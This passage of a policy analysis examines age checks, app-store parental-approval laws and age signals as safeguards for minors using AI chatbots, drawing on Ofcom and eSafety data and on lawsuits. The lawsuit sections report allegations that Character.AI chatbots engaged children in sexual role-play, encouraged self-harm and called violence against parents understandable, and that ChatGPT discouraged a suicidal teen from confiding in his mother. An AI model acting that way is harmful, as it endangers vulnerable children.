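Traffic data also suggest that some users look for sites without age checks, as the 14-year-old did. Ofcom used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, to compare sites that introduced checks in July 2025 with sites that never did. Visits to the sites that introduced checks fell sharply. Of the 17 sites without checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has slipped as sites without them have climbed the rankings.

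American studies cited in Ofcom's report found the same thing after states passed their own laws. Lang and colleagues found that internet searches for sites that obeyed the law fell, while sites that ignored it strengthened their position. Two newer papers, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues, used data on site visits and also found users moving to sites without checks.

Those figures include adults, who probably account for most of the traffic. Adults who switch sites to avoid showing a passport aren't the people the checks are meant to protect. The studies therefore show that checks are easy to avoid, but not how many minors avoid them. Total visits to about 21,000 adult sites in Britain also fell by roughly a third after the checks began, so not everyone who left a site with checks went to one without them. Some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs to appear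 to be abroad.

### Australia's rule for under-16s

Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed children just before the rule took effect and again a few months later, when the survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15 (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*). The share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). The share who used a platform at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The falls were statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular (Deccan Chronicle, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026).

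The number of account holders had fallen by about a fifth, but hardly any children had stopped using social media. Most under-16s who had accounts before the rule still had them in March or had opened new ones. eSafety blames the platforms for not using effective age checks, and it is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double.

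In a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said the scan had wrongly put them over 16 (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)). Children may exaggerate their success at passing as older, and Pureprofile sells research to marketers. The first figure is probably more important, because even perfect face scans would have made little difference to the 69% who never had one.

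The Australian data also include an early test of whether children barred from social media turn to chatbots, which the ban doesn't cover. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's chatbot use. However, a survey of about 800 children could easily miss a shift of a few percentage points, and so few children left social media that there was little use to shift to chatbots.

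### Evasion

Minors get past age checks in several ways. Some use an adult's account, document or face, sometimes with the adult's help. Others use a false document or try to fool the camera. Some use a VPN to appear to be in a country that doesn't require age checks.

In Ofcom's research, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a strong age check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. In a separate survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach material or features meant for older people. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million afterwards, but the data don't separate children from adults. The survey figures are probably too low, as Ofcom accepts, because children may not admit to getting round the checks.

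These figures also use the wrong denominator for judging how well age checks work. Many children never wanted anything behind an age check, so 5% of all children could be a large share of those who tried to get past one. Nobody has measured that share reliably.

Lavermicocca and colleagues surveyed 154 adult sites in four European countries and tested age checks with two kinds of attack. One kind produces a valid result without a genuine check. The other avoids the check by reusing somebody else's proof or exploiting a flaw in how the site connects to the checking company. They found weaknesses in every type of check, including some that could be exploited with cheap, widely available methods. They judged most types, including face estimates and documents with selfies, to be largely ineffective in practice, and concluded that many sites run checks mainly to satisfy the regulator.

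The researchers acknowledge that regulators may only want to stop children who stumble on pornography or make a half-hearted attempt to reach it. By that standard, a check that a skilled tester can defeat may still be worthwhile, and Ofcom's tracking suggests that many children do give up at the first barrier. The researchers respond that every adult loses privacy to the check, so a weak check has to protect children enough to justify that loss. They also consider people who sell ready-made proofs of age, which would let children with no technical skill get past the check.

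### The trade body's reply

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) represents companies that sell age checks, so it has a strong interest in blaming failures on something other than the checks. It told Ofcom that attacks are few and usually succeed only where a service has switched off or weakened a key safeguard. If so, the remedy is to enforce the rules properly.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that age checks fail because they are poorly implemented. The dating services that let teenagers in had left out safeguards that Ofcom recommends, and they began to add them once Ofcom intervened. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those had either introduced checks or blocked British users. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £730,000, and its site now has checks. eSafety, which has no commercial interest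 in age checks, also blames poor implementation for the Australian results.

In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the large company that owns Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography. Aylo has a stake in device checks, so its complaints about site-by-site checks should be treated with the same caution as the AVPA's praise.

The AVPA's explanation is incomplete. The European researchers found weaknesses across mechanisms and providers, which a few careless sites are unlikely to explain. New sites can also open faster than regulators can act against them, and Ofcom found checks on about 90% of the busier pornography sites but on no more than a quarter of the least visited. Rescorla and colleagues add that, whatever regulators do, a system that stopped every minor would also have to block large numbers of adults.

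### What carries over to chatbots

An obscure companion app is probably most like a small pornography site. It has few staff and little money, may operate abroad, and gains users whenever a larger competitor starts checking ages. The price of age checks is a minor obstacle, since the services in Ofcom's sample typically paid about 6p per check, but losing customers is a bigger one. A minor refused by a well-known companion service could search for another, as the 14-year-old boy did with pornography sites.

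ChatGPT and Gemini are better suited to age checks because minors' chatbot use is concentrated on a few services run by large companies that a regulator can find and fine. These services also mostly don't need to turn minors away. Rescorla and colleagues expect minors to have less reason to evade safer default settings than outright blocks. A teenager who can still get help with chemistry may not bother to fake her age, but she may well do so if the restricted version won't let her talk to a character she has grown attached to. Evasion would therefore probably be worst among the children the law is most meant to protect.

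Chatbot accounts are also easier to check than anonymous visits to a website, because the service can remember the result. Checking people only when they ask for something reserved for adults would reduce the number of checks further. Social media services that do this found that between 2% and 5% of their British users completed a check in any month. The approach suits sexual role-play, which a company can restrict to users who pass a check, but not conversations about suicide, which can begin during ordinary homework help without the user asking for an adult feature.

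Age inference is more promising on chatbots than on other services because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. But it is weakest in the first conversations, and a child can become attached to a chatbot before the software has determined their likely age. OpenAI's policy of treating users as minors when their age is uncertain would close that gap if it covered every new account, although many adults would then start with restrictions they didn't want.

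Chatbot companies could show whether their age checks work by publishing the share of known minors their systems treat as adults and the share of adults they restrict by mistake. Otherwise, a regulator could repeat the comparison Ofcom made for social media. Ofcom already surveys how many children use chatbots, most recently for *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). If it could require each company to report how many British accounts it treats as belonging to under-18s, a total far below the survey estimate would be strong evidence that the checks miss many children.

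## Age rules for app stores and operating systems

Apple and Google could check a teenager's age once, so that each service doesn't have to repeat the check, because their stores supply most phone apps and their software runs before any app opens. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws requiring this. Under the app-store model, the store establishes the user's age and asks a parent to approve a minor's downloads. Under the signal model, whoever sets up the device enters an age, and the operating system sends each app the user's age bracket.

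### Parental approval in the app store

Utah, Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have chosen the app-store model. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) contain the current rules of Utah's SB 142. If the 14-year-old lived in Utah and opened an app-store account after 6 May 2027, this is what should happen:

1. The store asks for her age category (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult) and verifies the answer by a commercially available method. For a minor, this includes a parent's statement of her age.
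2. The store links her account to a parent's. It has to verify that the account holder is an adult, but a reasonable belief that this adult is her parent is enough.
3. When she tries to download the companion chatbot, the store shows her father what personal data the app collects and shares, along with its age rating and content description if the store has them. He has to accept or decline.
4. If he accepts, the app asks the store for her age category and for confirmation of his consent. After a "significant change" to the app, the store has to ask him again.

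If a parent ignores a child's request for an app, the app stays blocked. This removes the main weakness of ordinary parental controls, that many parents never turn them on. The protection then depends largely on how carefully the parent decides. The parent has a short description and a rating usually based on the chatbot maker's own answers, and may approve the app just to end an argument with the child.

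The amendments also cover browsers, search engines and messaging apps that come with the phone. Developers of these apps must request the user's age category the first time someone opens them. The amendments exempt "core operating system functions", and it is unclear whether an assistant such as Siri AI would count as one. The law's Senate sponsor, Todd Weiler, defends it by arguing that most businesses already accept that minors can't enter into contracts, according to Deseret News (2026). Downloading an app usually means agreeing to its terms, so Weiler wants app stores to follow the same principle.

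### Where the laws stand

Only the Texas app-store law is in force so far. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the dates for the others.

| Law | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 2420 | App store | In force while an appeal continues |
| Alabama HB 161 | App store | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Utah SB 142 | App store | Starts 6 May 2027 |
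| Louisiana HB 570 | App store | Starts 1 July 2027, after a year's delay |
| California AB 1043 | Signal | Starts in 2027 |
| Federal H.R. 3149 | App store | Proposed |

Texas's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025. The advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, had sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Pitman compared the law to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). He also objected that the law compels speech by requiring stores and developers to publish ratings and descriptions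 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025).

Pitman applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a state must show that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed and let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. The majority reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even if the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Rules on commercial speech face a looser test, which requires only a reasonable fit between the state's aim and its methods. The majority also thought Pitman had gone too far by blocking the law for everyone instead of only for those who sued. The third judge, Haynes, agreed with the outcome but did not join the reasoning.

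On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene and gave no explanation. The appeals court heard full arguments on 4 August, and much of the debate was about whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall. The judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman to weigh the law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones, according to *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026). CCIA expects the full case to take months or years.

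In the case over Texas's SB 2420, the Fifth Circuit quoted a brief from two campaign groups which said that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, often inside apps that the stores presented as safe for young teenagers. But the reasoning that helped Texas may not help a state that wants a certified allowlist. The judges suggested that SB 2420 might not regulate speech, partly because it doesn't target any particular content. A certifier would judge a chatbot by its replies to children, so a court could well apply the stricter test to a law that made certification compulsory.

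Utah avoided a similar fight by amending its law so that only minors and their parents can enforce it, through lawsuits. That left CCIA with no state official to sue, and it dropped its case in April 2026. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* (2026) warns that companies may have to wait for a family to sue before they can challenge the law again.

### California's age signal

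California's AB 1043 requires much less of Apple and Google. The operating system must ask whoever sets up an account for the user's age or birth date. When the user downloads an app, its developer must request the user's age bracket. The operating system returns one of the same four brackets that Utah uses, without a name or birth date. According to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025), the developer must treat the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age unless it has clear evidence to the contrary.

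AB 1043 doesn't make app stores block a minor's download or ask a parent to approve it. The bill once contained parental controls, but the Senate removed them, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1043* (2025). It now gives developers a way to learn the ages that other California laws require them to know. If a companion chatbot's maker learned that a user was 14, it would have to follow those other laws, but AB 1043 alone would not require it to turn the user away.

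California's law covers computers as well as mobile devices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), whereas Utah's rules cover only phones and tablets. This breadth alarmed volunteers who write free software, because the law could be read as making them responsible for collecting ages. Rescorla reports on Educated Guesswork that the developers of MidnightBSD, a free operating system, and DB48X, a calculator program, responded by banning the use of their software in California.

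A second bill, AB 1856, would exempt qualifying distributors of open-source software. The Senate passed it 39–0 in August 2026 and the Assembly agreed 69–0 the next day, leaving it to await Governor Gavin Newsom's signature, according to CyberInsider (2026).

### What Apple and Google offer

Apple began applying the Texas rules on 4 June 2026, but only to new accounts. Anyone opening an account must confirm whether they are 18 or over. Those under 18 must join a Family Sharing group, in which a parent approves every App Store download and purchase (iClarified). A parent can later withdraw approval, which stops the app from opening on the iPhone. Many Texan teenagers already had Apple accounts, so the rules will probably take years to reach most of them.

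According to PPC Land's *Apple activates Texas SB 2420 age rules for App Store* (2026), Apple's Declared Age Range API returns a user's age bracket to apps, along with whether parental controls are on and how Apple established the age, such as by credit card or government ID. A chatbot could therefore give more weight to an age backed by a document than to one that somebody typed in.

The tool works worldwide, but where no law requires sharing, the user or a parent can refuse to share the user's age bracket. Texans aren't supposed to have that choice, but in August 2026 a developer reported in *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer forum, that some of them could still decline, and that the app then received no age.

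Google's counterpart for Android apps is the Play Age Signals API. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026*, another law firm's guide, advises developers that they must adopt both companies' tools to comply with the state laws. Old phones limit the reach of an age signal built into the operating system. More than 40% of Android devices run versions that no longer get security updates, and Rescorla doubts that Google could add new age tools to them. The app-store model works better on these phones because Google can apply a rule to an account whenever its owner downloads something.

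Apple does more in some other countries. It blocks downloads of apps rated 18+ until the App Store confirms that the user is an adult, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. In Britain, it filters content until users prove they are adults. The British system treats a user of unknown age as a child, so it protects children even if their parents have done nothing. It is less useful against chatbots, because such filters mainly look for explicit material. The 18+ rule applies to a companion chatbot only if the app has that rating.

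### What the rules do about chatbots

For general-purpose chatbots, the age bracket may be more useful than the parent's veto. OpenAI's software has little information about a new user's age in the first conversations, but a bracket from the phone could put a 14-year-old in the teenage version from her first message. In Utah, when a developer first applies its safety settings, it must use the lower age if its own data and the store's disagree. A girl whose phone lists her as an adult should therefore still get the teenage settings if the developer's data puts her at 14. However, neither legal model requires a chatbot to have a teenage version or sets a standard for one.

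Utah lets a developer ask the app store to block all minors' accounts from downloading its app, which is a simpler option for companies whose companion chatbots already ban minors. This would cost the developer almost nothing, so a company that claimed to exclude minors would have little excuse for not using it.

Chatbots added in an update are harder to control. In Texas, a change counts as significant if it materially alters what an app does or how people experience it, so adding a chatbot to a messaging app would probably trigger a new request to parents. Utah's original law had the same rule, but the 2026 amendments deleted it. A significant change in Utah now means a new category of data, a different age rating or content description, or an app's first advertisements or in-app purchases. A messaging app could add a companion chatbot without doing any of these.

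Utah's amendments also deleted an exemption for apps that connect people directly to emergency services or crisis hotlines. Texas has kept an exemption for emergency services. A Utah teenager may therefore have to ask a parent before downloading a helpline's app, and a frightened child who can't easily do that could be left with a chatbot she already has.

A parent can refuse to approve a companion app, but the child can still open the same chatbot in a browser. None of the enacted laws requires a chatbot's website to find out a user's age. A New York bill would require websites to request an age signal, but Rescorla points out that browsers have no standard way to send one and that the bill doesn't require them to.

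An early draft of California's AB 1856 would have required all browsers and websites to request and collect users' ages, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Legislators dropped that requirement and EFF withdrew its opposition to the bill, though it still regards AB 1043 as a threat to privacy and anonymity. Legislators could write a narrower rule for chatbots that applies only to sites that offer them.

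Web access could easily undo most of the benefit of parental approval. Suppose the store knows the true age of 80% of minors, half of those minors have no other route to the chatbot, such as its website or a laptop, and 70% of that half have parents who refuse the app. Parental approval then protects 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70, or 28%, of minors. If every parent refused, it would protect 40%. Closing enough other routes to raise the share without one from 50% to 90% would protect about 50% of minors, even if the refusal rate stayed at 70%.

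**Self-declared age.** California accepts whatever age somebody enters. Legislators usually forbid this on websites because children lie, but Rescorla argues that it works better on a device that a parent buys and sets up. Ordinary parental controls stay off unless a parent turns them on, whereas here a parent who wants no restrictions has to enter a false age. But a 14-year-old who sets up her own phone can enter any birth date.

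Utah's law requires every developer with an app in a store to request the user's age category, including the makers of calculators and weather apps. Rescorla objects that this gives companies sensitive information about children that they don't need, and forces developers to change apps that work the same way for everyone. An Alaskan bill would go further and require every developer to offer parents daily time limits, so a calculator app would have to record how long each child used it.

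Rescorla would require an app to ask whether a user is a minor only if the answer would change how the app behaves. Alone, that test would leave a loophole for chatbots, because the maker of a companion app with no teenage mode could say that the answer changes nothing. A second version of the proposal closes this loophole by starting from the legal duties that protect minors. An app would have to either follow those rules for every user or ask which users are minors. A calculator could ignore the system, but a companion chatbot could not if the law restricted what companions may do with minors.

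A developer whose app requests a child's age bracket every day can work out the birth date that the brackets are meant to hide. If the bracket changes from "13 to 15" on 3 March to "16 or 17" on 4 March, the child turned 16 on 4 March. Several laws and bills therefore limit routine requests to one every 12 months.

The age bracket then goes out of date. If the app checks on 1 January and the user turns 18 on 1 February, it will treat her as a minor for another 11 months. The average delay is six months, so about half of the 18-year-olds who had the app before turning 18 would still have the version for minors.

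This mistake can only make a user seem too young, so it doesn't expose children to anything. It could annoy a lot of new adults, though, and some would presumably look for a chatbot that didn't ask their age. Rescorla suggests keeping the annual limit but letting users ask for an earlier check. Utah allows an earlier check when the developer reasonably suspects that an account has changed hands or that somebody is misusing it outside the verified age category, but an 18-year-old stuck in the teenage version doesn't clearly fit either case.

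### Who should do the checking

Meta and Aylo want devices and app stores to establish users' ages. This would save both companies the cost of checking, and they would lose fewer of the users who leave when a site asks for a passport. They still have a reasonable case, because a parent could enter a child's age once instead of in each of 40 apps, and the same age signal would apply across services. The boy in Ofcom's panel who moved from Pornhub to 25 other sites would have faced the same check on each, provided that the sites obeyed the signal.

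The case is weaker when Meta's own chatbot is the risk. A store can tell Meta that a user is 14 but can't switch off Meta AI inside Instagram, so Meta would still have to restrict the chatbot or make it safe.

Apple and Google object to broad age-verification mandates. Apple complained in November 2025 that Texas would make people hand over sensitive data before downloading any app, even one for weather or sports. In June 2025, Google's Kate Charlet argued that central checks by app stores would create privacy risks and protect children inadequately, according to PPC Land. Both companies would pay for the checks, and extra steps before a download could cost them sales. Google also has a commercial interest in its own chatbot, Gemini.

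Google supported California's law, which requires only a stated age, so it seems to object mainly to verification and parental consent, and less to sending an age signal. Apple also already runs an age signal, and prefers that families choose whether to share it. It tells developers that they are "solely responsible" for complying with the law, so it would be up to chatbot makers to act on whatever age Apple sends.

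ITIF's opt-in child flag would avoid several of these problems. Adults would not have to prove their age, and apps such as calculators could ignore the flag. Because it has no age brackets, an app couldn't work out a child's birthday by seeing them change brackets when they turn 16. The flag would also cover websites, where the state laws are weakest, though browsers would need a standard way to send it.

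The flag is simple, but it would not distinguish a 9-year-old from a 17-year-old. A chatbot company that wanted to give them different versions would have to ask for their ages separately. The larger problem is that the flag is optional. Fewer than half of American parents say they use the controls on their children's phones, and children whose parents never switched on the flag would look like adults to every chatbot. Legislators could fix this by combining the flag with California's question at setup, so that the phone switched on the flag whenever the stated age was under 18.

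## What each approach would have done in the known incidents

Since October 2024, several American families have sued Character.AI or OpenAI over chatbots that they blame for a child's death or injury. Their court papers and testimony often describe the child's phone, the parents' settings and how the child found the app, so we can ask of each case whether an allowlist or an age check would have kept the child out. Nearly all of these details are the families' allegations. Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer* reports that Character.AI expressed sympathy for the families who sued in September 2025 and defended its safety work. Google, which those families also sued, said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

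### J.F. and the 12+ rating

J.F., an autistic boy in Texas, was 15 when he downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023. The fullest account is *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (A.F. and A.R., 2024), from the lawsuit his mother filed with another parent. His parents banned social media, limited his free screen time to two hours a day and set Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+ until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them.

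Within months J.F. had lost 20 pounds, stopped wanting to leave the house and become violent. His mother took his phone in September 2023 and searched his texts, emails and notes, but found nothing. She discovered the app in November only because he had sent a sibling a screenshot while trying to get them to install it. She told the Senate in *Testimony of A.F.* (2025) that the chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself and had called killing his parents an understandable response to screen limits. When she testified, he was living in a residential treatment centre.

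J.F.'s parents didn't have an allowlist, so this case doesn't show that allowlists fail. Their setting allowed every app with a low enough age rating, whether or not anybody had examined it. That is closer to a blocklist whose entries depend on what app makers tell the store. If the parents had also required approval for each download, which Apple's Ask to Buy feature allows, they would have received a request for Character.AI. They might have approved it, since the store presented it as suitable for 12-year-olds. But they would have known its name seven months earlier, and known where to look when their son's behaviour changed.

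A certified allowlist would have done no better than the parents' filter if the certifier had relied on the store's rating. Testing would probably have kept Character.AI off the list. Researchers from the family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025), working with the campaign group Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots on accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about 13 an hour. Both groups campaign against such products and may have counted generously, and they ran the test two years after J.F.'s download. Even so, an afternoon of testing would have shown a certifier how harmful the app was.

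Ratings affect who gets in. Character.AI's rating in Apple's store rose to 17+ in July 2024, and lawyers for another family allege that children then complained in reviews that they had lost access. The filter on J.F.'s phone would have blocked the app from that month. CBS News later reported that the app was rated 17+ in Apple's store but "Teen" in Google's, so a similar filter on an Android phone could still have let it through.

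Burtell and Thayer (2026) use J.F.'s case in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* to argue for a federal app-store law. They write for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative group that wants parents to control children's AI accounts. The proposed law's parental consent requirement would probably have helped J.F. Telling Character.AI his age bracket would have achieved little, because the company accepted 15-year-olds.

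J.F.'s parents have since locked his iPad in a safe and given him a phone that can only call and text. The lawsuit alleges that he can still reach Character.AI at school, which controls on his own devices would not prevent, and that he has said he will use it again at the first chance.

### Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and B.R.

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, downloaded Character.AI from Apple's App Store in April 2023, just after he turned 14. His parents had delayed his use of the internet and warned him about strangers and bullying. But they had never heard of generative AI, and when they did learn of such products, they thought they were creative games, according to the family's lawsuit. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), his mother alleges that the chatbots engaged him in sexual role-play and that one posed as a licensed psychotherapist. She says that when he confided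 suicidal thoughts, no chatbot told him to talk to a person and nobody alerted an adult. He died by suicide in February 2024.

Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, was 13 when she downloaded the Character.AI app in August 2023. The company said that Apple's 12+ rating meant she didn't need a parent's approval, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Her parents say they didn't know she used it. Their lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), allege that she told only the chatbots about her suicidal thoughts. She died by suicide that November.

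An allowlist would have required both children's parents to decide whether to allow Character.AI before the children could open it, but the parents might not have refused. Sewell's parents thought AI apps were a kind of game, and a request for a game rated 12+ looks harmless. A list drawn up by people who had tested the chatbots would have been much safer than one that depended on what parents knew in 2023.

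The allowlist would also have had to cover devices other than Sewell's phone. His parents sometimes took the phone away after he became attached to the chatbots. According to the lawsuit, he then looked for old devices, and once used his mother's computer, which he needed for schoolwork, to open a new email address and Character.AI account. In the days before his death, he tried her Kindle and her work computer.

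He went to those lengths after months of daily use, so they don't show that he would have evaded an allowlist from the start. A 14-year-old who taps an interesting app and is blocked has much less reason to search the house for another device. Either gate would therefore have been most likely to work in April 2023, before he had grown attached to any character.

Garcia asked Congress for age assurance, and J.F.'s mother asked for neutral third-party certification. Each remedy would have needed part of the other. Character.AI marketed its app as safe for children 12 and over, so a perfect age check in 2023 would have identified Sewell, Juliana and J.F. as teenagers and let them in. The check would have protected them only if someone had first decided that the app wasn't fit for anyone under 18.

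The company may not have needed an age check to know that Sewell and J.F. were minors. The lawsuits allege that both made this clear in their chats. In a later case reported by Fortune (2025), a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a journalist after she told it she was a child. Sewell paid the $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card he normally used for school snacks, so a payment didn't show that the customer was an adult.

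The youngest child in these lawsuits is B.R., the daughter of the second parent in the Texas case. When she was nine, a sixth-grader at an after-school youth group showed her Character.AI. She installed it on her own device, and her lawyers presume she gave a false age. She used it for almost two years, and her mother alleges it exposed her to sexual conversations throughout. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a similar case in which the mother of a girl about to start sixth grade found sexual and threatening messages from Character.AI and at first thought an adult predator had written them.

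A typed birth date wouldn't stop a child like B.R., but a face scan almost certainly would. With the margin of error assumed earlier, a scan with a pass mark of 18 would almost never mistake a nine-year-old for an adult, but it would pass about 12% of 15-year-olds on each attempt. The details of the check would therefore matter more for older children such as J.F.

### Parents who knew the app or had tried to block it

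In most of these families, the parents didn't know the chatbot existed. The mother of "Nina", a girl in New York who was 15 when her family sued, did know. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, she thought the chatbots helped with creative writing and that the app was suitable for 12-year-olds. She also set time limits. Gold reports an allegation that, as the app was about to lock for the day, Nina told a character she wanted to die, and that the chatbot carried on the conversation.

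An allowlist kept by Nina's mother would have included Character.AI. This is the clearest case for a certifier, because a careful parent had looked at the product and misjudged it. An effective ban on under-18s would also have kept Nina out.

In December 2024, Nina's mother read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked Character.AI. Nina then attempted suicide. She survived and has stopped using the app. J.F. attacked his mother when she took his phone, and Sewell died five days after his mother confiscated his phone.

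These sequences suggest that cutting off an attached child carries risks that refusing a new user doesn't. They don't prove that losing the chatbot caused the crises, since parents tend to step in when a child is already doing badly. A family that turns on an allowlist after a child has used a chatbot for two years is cutting that child off, and so is a company that bans its existing under-age customers.

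The case of "T.S.", a 13-year-old from Colorado, is a harder test for allowlists than J.F.'s. She needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents worried about social media, so they blocked internet and app access with Google's Family Link and vetted every app she asked for, according to their lawyers. That is very close to an allowlist, but in August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI.

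T.S.'s lawyers blame "device and app backdoors" but don't identify the route. She could have used a browser inside an approved app, a computer at school or somebody else's phone, so it is impossible to say whether a better-built allowlist would have stopped her. The case does show that a family can do nearly everything right and still have a gap in its allowlist. An age check at Character.AI would have applied to T.S. however she reached the service, because the company would have run it.

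### Character.AI bans minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and the ban took effect in late November. Minors could still use a feature called Stories, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company. The ban did not exist when Sewell, Juliana and J.F. signed up. Under it, all six of the Character.AI children above would have been too young for open-ended chat.

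The company's ability to enforce the rule is much more doubtful. CBS News reported that 60 Minutes reporters could easily lie about their age and reach the adult version, which still allowed open-ended chat. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked. Kentucky also alleges that the company lacks effective age verification.

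60 Minutes ran only one test, and adults carried it out. Character.AI's own age estimates might reasonably have placed an adult reporter over 18, while a 13-year-old who typed a false birth date might have been identified as a minor after a few days. Nobody outside the company has published how many minors it still treats as adults. Until the company checks everyone's age more reliably, the ban mainly covers children who gave their real age, which B.R. probably didn't do.

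There is no good public data on where the young users went either. Some presumably stayed and gave a false age, and others may have tried smaller companion apps. The easiest option was to switch to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Meta AI, which required no deception because their terms all allowed minors (Good Morning America, 2025). A teenager who moved from a romantic character to ChatGPT may well have been safer, but the safety of one who wanted to talk about suicide would have depended on how ChatGPT handled such conversations.

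Meta has chosen a middle course. According to ITIF, it bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves. This rule would probably help families like Sewell's, whose parents didn't know what he was doing, more than families like Nina's, whose mother had already given permission.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after talking to ChatGPT about suicide for about five months. His family's lawsuit, as Burtell and Thayer describe it, alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI's moderation software flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm content, rising from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April. The family alleges that the company never stopped a conversation or notified his parents.

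An age check would have changed little. OpenAI accepts users aged 13 and over, so Adam was allowed to use ChatGPT. The age prediction that OpenAI introduced later would at most have moved him to the teenage version.

Parents writing their own allowlist would probably have included ChatGPT for schoolwork. A certifier could have excluded it, and a device that followed the Youth AI Safety Institute's current ratings would exclude it now. Excluding ChatGPT would have blocked it on any of Adam's devices that used the list, but it would also have denied the most popular chatbot to every other teenager with the same list. Many parents would probably override the block the first time their child needed help with an essay.

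For a case like this, it is more useful to ask how ChatGPT treats minors who are allowed to use it. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user with suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. In Adam's case, even a low alert rate might have been enough to reach a parent. Suppose each flagged message had a 1% chance of alerting a parent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alert from 300 messages would have been 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

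Real alerts are less reliable than that, because software that misses one message will tend to miss similar ones, and an alert reaches only a parent who has already linked accounts. OpenAI would also have to limit false alarms. It has estimated that about 1.2 million people a week, of all ages, express suicidal intent to ChatGPT. But in Adam's case the software had detected the danger hundreds of times without needing to know his age. The step that failed came after detection, and neither an allowlist nor an age check would have provided it.

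### The cases side by side

The table gives a judgement about each child's first use of the product. It assumes that the allowlist was on the child's own device, that a certifier had actually tested the chatbot, and that the age check was stronger than a typed birth date and came with a rule barring minors.

| Child | How the child got in | Allowlist kept by parents | Allowlist kept by a certifier | Age check with a ban on under-18s |
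|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.F., 15 | 12+ rating passed his parents' Apple filter | Uncertain: parents would have had to see past the rating | Probably blocks | Probably blocks; a weak face scan might not |
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Downloaded from Apple's store, rated 12+ | Uncertain: parents took AI apps for games | Probably blocks | Probably blocks |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Downloaded at 12+ without her parents' knowledge | Uncertain | Probably blocks | Probably blocks |
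| B.R., 9 | Older child showed her the app; probably gave a false age | Uncertain: it looked like a children's app | Probably blocks on her own device | Almost certainly blocks |
| Nina, 15 when her family sued | Mother allowed it, with time limits | Fails | Probably blocks | Probably blocks |
| T.S., 13 when her family sued | Unknown route past Family Link | Failed in practice | Fails if the same route stays open | Probably blocks by any route |
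| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT accepted users of his age | Probably approves ChatGPT | Depends on the standard | Blocks only if OpenAI barred minors, which it doesn't |

The last column slightly overstates the benefit of age checks. It depends on the assumption that Character.AI would have adopted both a ban and a strong age check while it was marketing the app to 12-year-olds, which only a law could have made it do. The certifier's column depends on a similar assumption, because no tester was vetting companion chatbots for children's phones in 2023.

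### What a few lawsuits can show

These cases show how a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. If 1,000 children would otherwise reach a dangerous chatbot and a control stops 900 of them, lawsuits can come only from the other 100, and the control will have failed in every one of those cases. J.F.'s filter and T.S.'s blocks may have worked for many families who never went to court.

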